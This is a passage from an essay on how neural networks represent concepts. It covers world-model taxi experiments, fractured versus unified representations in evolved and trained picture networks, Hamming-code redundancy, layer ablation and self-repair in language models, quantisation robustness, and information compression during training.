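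The variety of routes seems to matter more than their number. The noisy-path and random-walk models are the same size, and the noisy-path model trained on nearly twice as much text (8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion) because it went through its smaller data set five times. A shortest path never doubles back or goes off course, so training on such paths provides few examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

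A smaller model did better than the large one. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained narrower transformers on the random walks, with 384 numbers per layer instead of 1,600, and went through the data six times instead of once. With random detours at the 75% rate, their standard model completed 85% of rides, compared with 74% for the large model. The longer training may explain the improvement.

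They also compared four training objectives. A model can learn to predict the next turn, several future turns separately, several future turns jointly, or its own next hidden state. The last objective encourages the model to summarise the past in a form that it can update one move at a time.

| What the model learns to predict | Compression score | Effective dimensions of the hidden state | Success with 75% detours |
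|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| Eight further turns, separately | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| Eight further turns, jointly | 0.32 | 216 | 87% |
| Next turn and next hidden state | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

Teoh and colleagues present the last row as evidence that compact representations work better. The table supports this when compactness is measured by effective dimensions, because the two models with the fewest performed best under detours. The compression score is a much poorer predictor of detour performance, since the model that scored 0.32 did slightly better than the one that scored 0.65. With only four models, these patterns are suggestive at most.

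Changing the objective helps much less when the routes are all alike. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models on the shortest paths to predict up to eight turns, with a penalty that kept the predictions close to the hidden states of the actual route. The compression score rose from 0.11 to 0.14, and success with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%. Distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29, so the models got better at treating equivalent histories alike but worse at telling different ones apart.

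None of these methods produced a perfect map, and compactness had no simple relation to the remaining errors. Among the three random-walk models that Beckmann and colleagues compared, tighter packing went with fewer errors, even though overlapping directions are easier to confuse. In the large model, the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour was 48 degrees, and a wrong intersection was most active on 1.5% of steps. In the small model trained to predict its next hidden state, the angle was 42 degrees, and a wrong intersection was most active on 0.24% of steps.

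## Two networks that draw the same picture

The taxi models with a usable map also coped better with detours, so the models differed in performance as well as in storage. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that perform equally well, drawing practically the same picture but computing it in very different ways.

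### From coordinates to pixels

Each of these networks can draw only one picture. It receives a pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and a multiple of its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The researchers run the network once for each pixel to draw the whole picture. Positions run from −1 to 1, so a point and its mirror image have horizontal positions x and −x. Some units apply a bell curve to their input, which gives the same value for x and −x. If later units get all their horizontal information from such a unit, whatever they draw on the left is mirrored on the right.

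A hidden unit also produces one number for each pixel, so researchers can display its output as a picture and follow how the network builds the final picture. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more, and the site made the next 15 by randomly changing the networks that drew the chosen ones. The networks started small, and a change sometimes added a unit or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. Visitors had no set target, so someone whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot instead.

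The other network came from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error. Kumar and colleagues first tried this with the original design of Picbreeder's skull network, which is irregular, with some connections skipping several layers. Training got stuck in all three attempts, so they rebuilt the evolved network in regular layers, adding units that copy a value unchanged wherever a connection skipped layers. The rebuilt network does exactly the same calculation. They then gave a second network the same layers and units but random weights, and trained it on all 65,536 pixels of the picture for 100,000 steps.

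The two networks in a pair therefore differ only in their weights. Their shared design could implement the evolved network's solution, but training produced a different one.

### Fractured and entangled representations

A single row of pixels is enough to show how two calculations can agree everywhere and still differ. Let g(t) describe a dark spot. It has the same value for t and −t, and it is zero when t is more than 0.2 away from 0. Here are two formulas for a pair of eyes:

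g(|x| − 0.5)

g(x − 0.5) + g(x + 0.5)

Both formulas put one eye at 0.5 and one at −0.5, and they give the same value at every x. Changing the first 0.5 in each formula to 0.6 moves both eyes outwards in the first but only the right eye in the second.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if it computes one concept several times in disconnected pieces, as the second formula does with the eye, and *entangled* if concepts that should be independent interfere with each other. For example, a network might store the sum and the difference of eye size and mouth width, so that changing either number alters both features. A *unified factored* representation computes each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. The researchers treat it as an ideal that real networks may only approach.

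### Skull, butterfly and apple

To find out what a weight controls, Kumar and colleagues varied it through a range of values, kept the others fixed, and redrew the picture each time. They did this for three pictures.

| Picture | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Symmetric from the early layers on; one weight controls how far the mouth opens, another makes the skull wink | Not symmetric until the output layer; changing any weight distorts the skull |
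| Butterfly | Draws both wings with the same units, and they change together | Computes the wings separately; changing a weight often breaks the symmetry |
| Apple | Has separate units for background, body and stem; one weight swings the stem | Changing the apple's size also changes the stem, and the stem's colour changes with the background's |

The units of the evolved skull network produce only 24 different patterns. The units of the trained network produce many more, including fine ripples that look nothing like a skull.

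Networks made only of ordinary ReLU units developed the same disorder, so the mixture of unusual functions in the units doesn't explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network is well organised along combinations of units rather than single ones. They re-plotted the hidden layers along the directions in which their values vary most, and the patterns looked only slightly tidier. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which favours no particular set of axes. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, and the trained one still fell apart.

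These pairs are a stronger challenge to the view that competence is all that matters than models that pass a benchmark but fail elsewhere. A critic can always say that such a benchmark was too narrow. That reply isn't available for these pairs, because the picture already shows the network's output for every pixel. Only an intervention can distinguish the two networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations are equivalent in everything an observer sees but behave differently once somebody intervenes.

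However, the sweeps don't show that the evolved network is more stable in the sense of the first section. When its weights change, it draws a different skull instead of drawing the same one or repairing the damage. This is closer to the manipulability that Wilkenfeld's earlier account requires, and helps only if the task family includes other skulls.

### A coincidence or a rule?

The evolved skull network seems to be both more compact and better organised, which fits Tamir and Shech's view. But Kumar and colleagues deny that good organisation is the same as compression. They point out that the most compressed network for the skull might be unable to make it wink or widen its jaw.

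Suppose the skull's two eyes and its mouth are all 0.3 wide. Storing this number once for both eyes is unification. Using it for the mouth as well saves just as many bits, but then widening the mouth also enlarges the eyes, so the representation is entangled. The picture alone can't show that the eyes match by rule and the mouth by coincidence. The same problem arose with chairs, because unlabelled pictures don't show which factors a network should separate.

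At every step of the evolved network's development, somebody looked at 15 variations and decided which to keep. People like symmetry, as Kumar and colleagues note, and would have kept few descendants of a network whose variations all looked like scrambled faces. The trained network was fitted only to the image of the finished skull. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a network can contain this kind of structure, but weaker evidence about why the trained network lacks it.

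Kumar and colleagues put most weight on the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, left–right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, before anything that looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent instead optimized for the skull from the start. They also cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, which used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reproduce a given picture. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, so gradient descent doesn't seem to be the only cause of untidy networks. But that study removed the human visitors when it introduced the target, so it can't show whether the open-ended search or the visitors' judgement made the original networks tidy.

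Kumar and colleagues also analysed only three of the thousands of pictures that Picbreeder's visitors found, and they judged the organisation by eye. They chose sweeps that showed each network at its best, but published all the others too. A 2018 study by Huizinga and colleagues found that many Picbreeder networks have separate controls for features such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem, so the three are probably not flukes. The trained networks may be less representative of what gradient descent can do. The only training goal that Kumar and colleagues describe is reducing the pixels' squared error, and they leave open whether a penalty on complexity would help. The small network trained on modular addition also never found the rule without weight decay or similar pressure.

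### Untested predictions

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to do the most harm where training examples are scarce. A network that has learned a principle separately for each familiar region has nothing to apply in an unfamiliar one. They expect creativity to suffer too, because inventing a new kind of butterfly means changing some regularities while preserving others. They also expect further learning to require more training. If a model does arithmetic one way in calculus and another way in physics, learning a better method in calculus won't improve its physics.

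In the picture experiments, the sweeps are the only evidence for these predictions. A direct test would be to train both skull networks to draw a winking skull and count the steps each one needs. Kumar and colleagues don't report such a test, and the evolved network might not need fewer steps. A sweep changes one weight, or one group of weights, without aiming at a target, while gradient descent changes all of them to approach a target and can correct side effects as it goes.

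### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues argue that large models may have the same problem, and part of their evidence is uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. In spring 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list, but when asked to do the same with words in a sentence, it also changed other words. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

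Such failures show that an ability doesn't carry over from one context to another, but they don't show that the model has two copies of it. GPT-3 may have had a single way of adding and misread the question about birds. In the sentence GPT-4o had to edit, replacing "I" with "you" leaves "you am", and the model changed the verb to fit. A strong preference for grammatical sentences would produce this mistake even in a model with only one procedure for counting positions. That would be entanglement, which Kumar and colleagues also suspect, rather than fracture.

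Success is just as ambiguous on their view. GPT-4 adds the birds correctly, and they say it may have unified its ways of adding, but that better coverage could also hide a remaining fracture, as in the trained skull network. If so, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis, and only evidence from inside the models can test it.

That evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite the local rules in the Othello model and the parallel mechanisms that language models use for addition. But Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for numbers, weekdays and months, which is the kind of reuse that GPT-3 seemed to lack. A large model can evidently have a unified representation of one concept and a fractured representation of another.

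### Neurons with one job

Many neurons appear to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is fractured, entangled circuitry, whereas the standard explanation is superposition, the overlap of directions that made the taxi model confuse intersections.

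In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata blames the apparent disorder on design faults in early image networks and on weak tools for studying them. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of one such network, InceptionV1. After the design was improved, with model size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis, which for language models is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.

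A technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons in language models are sparse (only a few matter at a time), predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one model, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) used the same 2.9% limit to test 23 open models. In the four families of ordinary, fully connected models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

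Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what neurons contribute. According to the summary in *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, and models store facts in an interpretable form that is spread over many neurons. In experiments that resemble the weight sweeps, Shone and Dunlap changed a model's behaviour by adding the output of chosen neurons, which worked about as well as methods that need training. The interventions had recognisable effects, as in the evolved skull network, but Shone and Dunlap had picked neurons that looked relevant.

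These findings count against widespread entanglement in single neurons, but they provide much less evidence about fracture. The formula with two separate eyes is fractured because it computes "eye" twice, even though each term has one clear job. Likewise, most of the neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic have simple descriptions. To test for fracture, researchers have to check whether a model uses the same neurons wherever the same concept applies. The share of neurons with one job doesn't show this, and neither does the number active at a time. A large model might use more neurons because it represents more concepts or because it represents the same concepts more times.

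### Freeborn's hypothesis

Freeborn, working in the philosophy of science, reaches a view close to that of Kumar and colleagues. The *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*, which the Othello models seemed to fit, lists three ways in which the understanding of deep learning systems falls short of the scientific ideal. The systems' internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject. They don't explicitly reduce what they have learned to more basic principles. They also unify it only weakly, so their competence is fragmented. This would explain why a system can beat experts at one task and fail at another that people find easy.

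The two hypotheses differ over whether a fractured system understands anything. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" and deny that its network understands the regularities of what it draws. Under Freeborn's broader definition, the doughnut network understands that the surface has one hole, because one can derive the hole from the function the network learned. By the same reasoning, the trained skull network might understand that the skull is symmetric, provided that it compresses the pixels enough to rule out memorisation. The definition is based on whether a system can produce the right answer from a compact model, so it may not distinguish between models that are organised differently.

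In a later paper, Freeborn (2026), *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, explains why fragments should be the normal result of training. The argument has three steps:

- *Availability.* A large network can fit its data in many ways. It can even learn random labels perfectly, so there are always solutions that treat each region of the input separately.
- *Discoverability.* Gradient descent makes small local improvements. Fitting each region separately is easier than discovering that many regions follow the same rule.
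- *Stability.* Once the predictions are good enough, the error gives the network no reason to reorganise.

The result resembles what the philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a "monstrous" theory, a collection of claims in which evidence for one lends no support to the others. A network can leave this state if something else pushes it towards simplicity and the subject has a regularity that the network can represent. In Freeborn's example, modular addition, weight decay pushed the network towards simplicity. Freeborn conjectures that giving each number its own token also helped.

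This is also Freeborn's answer to a dispute about whether neural networks allow unifying explanations, which derive many facts from a few patterns of reasoning. Prasetya argued in 2022 that they don't, because each trained network needs its own very complicated derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that an explanation can be less unifying and still be an explanation. Freeborn thinks both sides are wrong to treat all networks alike, because the answer depends on how each network's training went.

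The skull fits all three steps. The evolved weights prove that a unified solution was available in the same design, gradient descent found another, and once the pixels matched, no error was left to reduce. But Freeborn's comparison of a ReLU network to a surface made of flat tiles, which can closely match a sphere without encoding its symmetry, is misleading, because a network built from flat pieces can still encode a symmetry. Two ReLU units are enough to compute |x|, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, and any later unit that takes only this sum as input is perfectly mirror-symmetric. The ReLU networks that Kumar and colleagues trained could have used this construction but didn't, so the obstacle was finding the solution.

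A penalty on complexity may not be the only way to overcome that obstacle. The taxi model trained on random walks had a usable map of Manhattan, and the models trained on shortest paths mostly did not. More varied data can make a patchwork of fragments inadequate, so that reducing the error pushes the network towards a common structure. Kumar and colleagues propose testing this with pictures by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and checking whether symmetry eventually appears in its hidden layers. They have not run the test, and they think more skulls could instead produce just more fragments and a lower error.

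## Language models with parts removed

A network that computes the same concept twice stores more than it needs, so it does worse on the criterion. But the second copy could be useful if something damages the first. Coding theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, describes this trade-off precisely.

Suppose a taxi on the driver's 10 by 10 grid records its position at 40 intersections in a row. Naming each intersection takes 7 bits, or 280 in all. Recording the starting point in 7 bits and each of the 39 moves in 2 bits takes only 85. If 00 stands for east and 10 for west, flipping the first bit of an eastward first move puts all 39 later positions two blocks too far west. In the list of intersections, a flipped bit makes only one position wrong, and a reader can spot the mistake because that position isn't next to the ones before and after it.

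A Hamming code, which the mathematician Richard Hamming published in 1950, adds redundancy that can repair an error. It turns 4 bits of data into 7 by adding three check bits, in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

With the data 1011 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, the full code is 0110011. Suppose position 6 flips, giving 0110001. Group 1 still has an even number of 1s, but groups 2 and 4 don't. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error. This works for any single error, including one in a check bit.

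Extra bits don't protect data just by being there. Writing 1011 twice takes 8 bits, one more than the Hamming code, but if the copies disagree, nobody can tell which is right. Engineers therefore often remove the redundancy left by a wasteful format, then add check bits designed for the errors they expect. With a Hamming code for every four bits, the taxi's 85-bit record grows to 154 bits, which is still much shorter than the original list, and one error in each block can be corrected.

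A requirement of minimality penalises redundancy that protects against errors, such as check bits, as well as redundancy that only wastes space, such as an inefficient format. The spare streets on a map and the extra frequencies in modular addition also protect against errors, although nobody added them for that purpose. Researchers remove parts of a language model and measure what still works to find out which kind of redundancy it has.

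### Deleting layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so researchers can skip a layer and pass the total on unchanged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next word, and models with more layers were more robust.

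A model can predict most next words correctly and still be seriously damaged. If it gets each step of a 20-step calculation right 95% of the time, it completes the whole calculation correctly only 36% of the time. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers from the intact versions. One Llama model recovered about 90% of its original score on tests that only require choosing between given answers, but 63% on tasks that require writing one. Retraining it specifically on school mathematics problems raised its accuracy on them from 0.9% to only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the layers were removed.

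Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama also made it worse at problems like (7 + 5) − 6, where the test required only the first token of the answer. Errors that build up over many steps therefore don't fully explain the drop in performance. Losing a layer affected Llama's summaries of news articles much less, so a layer can be redundant for one kind of task and essential for another.

Whether a layer counts as redundant also depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests. One replaces a layer with a copy of another, which removes the first layer's computation. The other swaps the two layers, which keeps both but changes their order. Deleting the layers chosen by the swap test damaged Qwen3-8B several times less than deleting those chosen by the replacement test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of test made no difference.

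### How later parts compensate

Removing small parts of a language model can have surprisingly little effect. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and three attention heads (units that copy information from one position to another) play a large part in producing it. The researchers measured the model's preference in *logits*, the scores it gives possible next words before converting them to probabilities. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mary's lead over John is 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate.

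McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would make backups useful.

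In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied a wider range of text and models and found that self-repair was partial, varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes overcorrected. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the running total by its own size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, to which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head amplifies everything else by 2%. The logit falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so rescaling has restored 0.19 of the lost 0.5 without any other part taking over the head's work.

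Other repair comes from heads that normally oppose the answer. *Copy suppression* means lowering the score of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. If the heads that promote "Mary" are removed, the suppressing heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name task to two such heads.

### Why ablation can mislead

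Researchers often infer a part's importance from the damage that removing it causes. This method underestimates the part's role if other parts compensate for its loss. It also misses the backups, which may contribute almost nothing while the main parts work. Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single parts in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Deleting every part that looks idle could therefore remove the backups that protect the model when other parts fail.

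Backup heads can be identified by measuring how much more damage removing a head does once the main heads are gone. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

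Several parts can also share a job without any of them being a backup. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports on models that answer questions about pictures. Where removing a group of attention heads changed the answer, removing any single head left it unchanged in 85.5% of cases for Qwen-VL 7B and 35.3% for PaliGemma 3B.

Setting a part's output to zero is a common way to remove its signal, but it can push the output far outside its usual range. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. Setting it to 5 removes the difference and stays within that range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such changes on one scale, λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. For a true statement, setting this neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −5.

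They used the scale to test whether self-repair is a reaction to damage at all. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied the signal from one or two important neurons and measured how much later parts contributed to the right answer. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution E of most of these parts was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes independently of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of 81 parts, 16 had a clearly positive γ and 52 had a clearly negative one, so those 52 opposed the signal even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens because this opposition stops, and that nothing switches on after the damage.

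The equation allows both this and the evidence for dormant backups, although the two seem to conflict. If own = 0 and γ = −1, a part subtracts 1 from the intact model's answer and nothing once the signal is gone. Losing that subtraction reduces the damage, although the part hasn't taken over any work. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the part adds nothing to the intact model's answer and 1 once the signal is gone. It looks idle and then does useful work, but it follows the same rule throughout. The tests on four models covered only one kind of question, so other tasks may involve different mechanisms. If the account is right, much of this redundancy is a side effect of how the model normally restrains its answers, and it resembles check bits only in its results.

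### Small models, shrunken weights and minimal representations

Engineers shrink trained models to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits, and pruning removes weights or whole parts. This is easy to confuse with two other kinds of smallness:

| What is small | Example |
|---|---|
| The number of parameters | A model trained with 410 million parameters instead of 12 billion |
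| The space the weights take after shrinking | A 12-billion-parameter model with its weights rounded to 4 bits |
| The information a representation keeps beyond what its task needs | A hidden layer that keeps "cat" and drops the collar |

Tamir and Shech's second factor defines minimality by how little irrelevant detail a model's hidden layers keep. Neither the number of weights nor the number of bits per weight measures this. Together they determine how much space the model takes, so a model with 4 billion 16-bit weights takes as much space as one with 16 billion 4-bit weights.

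### Does compression hurt larger models more?

In November 2026, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair across model sizes. They used six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and trained on the same text in the same order, and gave them sentences like the one about Mary and John. They switched off the heads that retrieve the right name, adjusting the number so that the direct loss was similar in every model. They then accounted for the damage as follows:

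H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost, and H is how much of the right name's lead was lost at the output. The difference between them is repair: R comes from weaker copy suppression, B from all other heads and layers, and N from the final normalisation. On 2,000 new sentences, the averages in logits were:

| Parameters | Direct loss D | Weaker suppression R | Other parts B | Normalisation N | Loss at output H |
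|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models made up for the entire loss, and the correct name's lead grew slightly. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss reached the output.

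Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models give the right name too large a lead and that later suppression corrects this. Suppression normally reduces the lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so reducing it can restore more of the lead in the smallest model when heads fail. During training, suppression and the excess it might correct broadly rose and fell together, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

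The table supports this explanation for the smallest model, but not for the sudden drop in repair between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Weaker suppression contributed nothing at 1.4 billion and slightly more at 2.8 billion, so the repair that disappeared had come from other parts. The largest model still has protective heads, and preventing them from responding increased the loss by another 0.30 logits. The researchers suggest that its many responding heads may partly cancel each other out, but they haven't tested this.

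They then rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. When they removed half of all heads at random, repair did not vary consistently with model size.

The title overstates these results. The largest model lost 0.58 logits from a lead of about 4.3, so on average the right name still scored well ahead. The researchers matched the direct loss across models, so they didn't compare how much damage compression does in the first place. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, rounding as many as 170 retrieval heads didn't produce the intended direct loss of 0.5 logits. The study shows that larger models repair less of a given loss on this task, but not that compression hurts them more overall.

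Studies of overall prediction error suggest the opposite. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models and found that rounding harms models more if they were trained on more text, but harms larger models less if the amount of text is the same. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. The harm depends roughly on training tokens per parameter, a ratio about 29 times lower in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the smallest. If the rule extends to models of that size, rounding should harm larger Pythia models less, even if they repair a smaller share of the damage.

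### Is a model like a compressed file?

*Scaling Laws for Precision* offers the tentative explanation that models trained on more text may pack more information into their weights, so disturbing the weights does more harm. This resembles the taxi's short record, but the number of parameters measures only a model's capacity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, point out that a network can memorise its data using much of its capacity or find a general solution that uses little. They prove that, under certain conditions, the extra bits needed to describe a suitable model grow roughly as λ log n, where n is the number of data points. This λ, the *learning coefficient*, is lower when more of the possible weight settings give nearly the same predictions. In Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with lower estimated coefficients generally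 tolerated more compression.

Tolerance of rounding can indicate that a model has learned a short description rather than a wasteful one. If the model has more capacity than the description needs, its weights can vary without changing the answers. But tolerance also depends on how training ended. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that the harm from rounding rises abruptly when engineers reduce the size of the training steps near the end, regardless of how much text the model has seen. Tolerance of rounding is therefore an uncertain measure of how much information a model stores.

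Damage to the weights can also leave information in a model but make it harder for the model to produce. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the weights in Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions that the intact model could answer both with and without a list of options. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still pick the answer from a list but no longer produced it without one. The first token of the right answer then typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Across nine languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its top-ranked token, but the chance that at least one of ten randomly sampled answers was right barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

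Strict marking may explain some of these failures. In one example, the intact model dates the discovery of the Azores to around 1427. The pruned model dates it to the 15th century, which is marked wrong even though 1427 is in that century. The results still differ from those for layer deletion, where even retraining didn't restore arithmetic.

Damaging a model's weights doesn't necessarily make it more sensitive to irrelevant details in its input. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, slang, emojis and other changes to questions. Llama 3 8B did about as well with 4-bit weights as with full-precision ones, and with some rounding methods its uncertainty better predicted which answers were wrong.

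### Reliability or understanding?

A Hamming code repairs four bits whether they encode a law of physics or four coin tosses. Surviving damage is therefore evidence of reliability but not, by itself, of understanding. A student who forgets a step of a proof can look it up in a backup text. If a logician instead works out the step from the meaning of "and", her repair is evidence that she has stored how the facts are related.

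A comparable test for a language model would be to remove a person's year of birth from the model and check whether it can work out the year from the person's age at death and year of death. The studies of self-repair show that a model can reach the same answer another way, but they don't test this, because the model might only be using a second copy of what was removed.

Failure after damage is also weak evidence that the intact model didn't understand. A logician who can no longer follow proofs after a stroke may have understood them well before. Likewise, a model with a quarter of its layers removed is a different system from the original. It is more reasonable to require stability under small disturbances that occur in ordinary use, such as the overlapping directions that made the taxi model confuse intersections.

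Removing parts of a model is more informative about understanding when it shows which abilities fail together. If Llama 3.1 8B uses one addition mechanism for numbers, weekdays and months, disabling that mechanism should damage all three, while separate copies could fail separately. Shrestha and colleagues found that layers whose removal damaged simple sums also tended to damage word problems when removed, which is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. But a layer contains many mechanisms, so a convincing test needs to disable a more specific part of the model and prevent backup mechanisms from hiding the damage.

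## How language models and people compress concepts

Deleting a quarter of a model's layers removes information whether or not the model needs it, but training may be more selective. *Learning is Forgetting* treats the training of a language model as lossy compression, in which the model keeps mainly the information that helps it predict text. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares this to an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't hear. The information a compressor can safely discard depends on who will use the result, since an MP3 would probably leave out the sound of a dog whistle, which dogs can hear.

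### Measuring information in a large model

As in the information bottleneck, the researchers compare two quantities, which they call complexity and expressivity. Complexity, I(x;h), is the information that the hidden values h contain about the text so far, and expressivity, I(y;h), is the information they contain about the text that follows.

Dividing every unit's output into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did with small networks, would take far too much memory in a model with thousands of units in each of 64 layers. *Learning is Forgetting* uses a cheaper method:

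1. Take the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token and rescale it to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare this direction with 100 random ones, and turn the similarities into 100 probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in a sample of text and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Do the same for each token's occurrences separately. The overall entropy minus the average of these separate entropies is the information that the layer keeps about the current token.

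Suppose each vector exactly matches one of four directions, and the vectors are spread evenly among them. The overall entropy is 2 bits. If all of a word's vectors match a single direction, each word's own entropy is zero and the layer keeps 2 bits about the current word. If each word's vectors are instead split evenly between two directions, as when "bank" has one direction for a riverbank and another for a lender, each word's own entropy rises to 1 bit and the layer keeps only 1 bit about the word. It may still store as much in total, because the other bit can now reflect the context.

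For this reason, the researchers also measured information about sequences of two, three and four tokens. Longer sequences occur too rarely to give reliable estimates. The method detects how hidden values cluster, as did the binning in the disputed experiments on small networks. Such clustering is not the same as a strict loss of information.

### Expansion, then compression

The main experiments used OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers released versions saved during training. On 10,000 passages of web text, the 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about the text that follows. Once its prediction error began to level off, it slowly lost information about the current token while keeping information about the next one. When the researchers measured longer sequences, both kinds of information fell. They suggest that earlier and later text are so alike that a model can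 hardly discard information about one without losing some about the other.

The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same course. The 1-billion-parameter model also expanded at first, but then fluctuated and drifted away from the theoretical limit. The researchers conclude that models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters do not compress well. However, they tested no OLMo2 model between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the Pythia models showed the reverse pattern. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding late in training.

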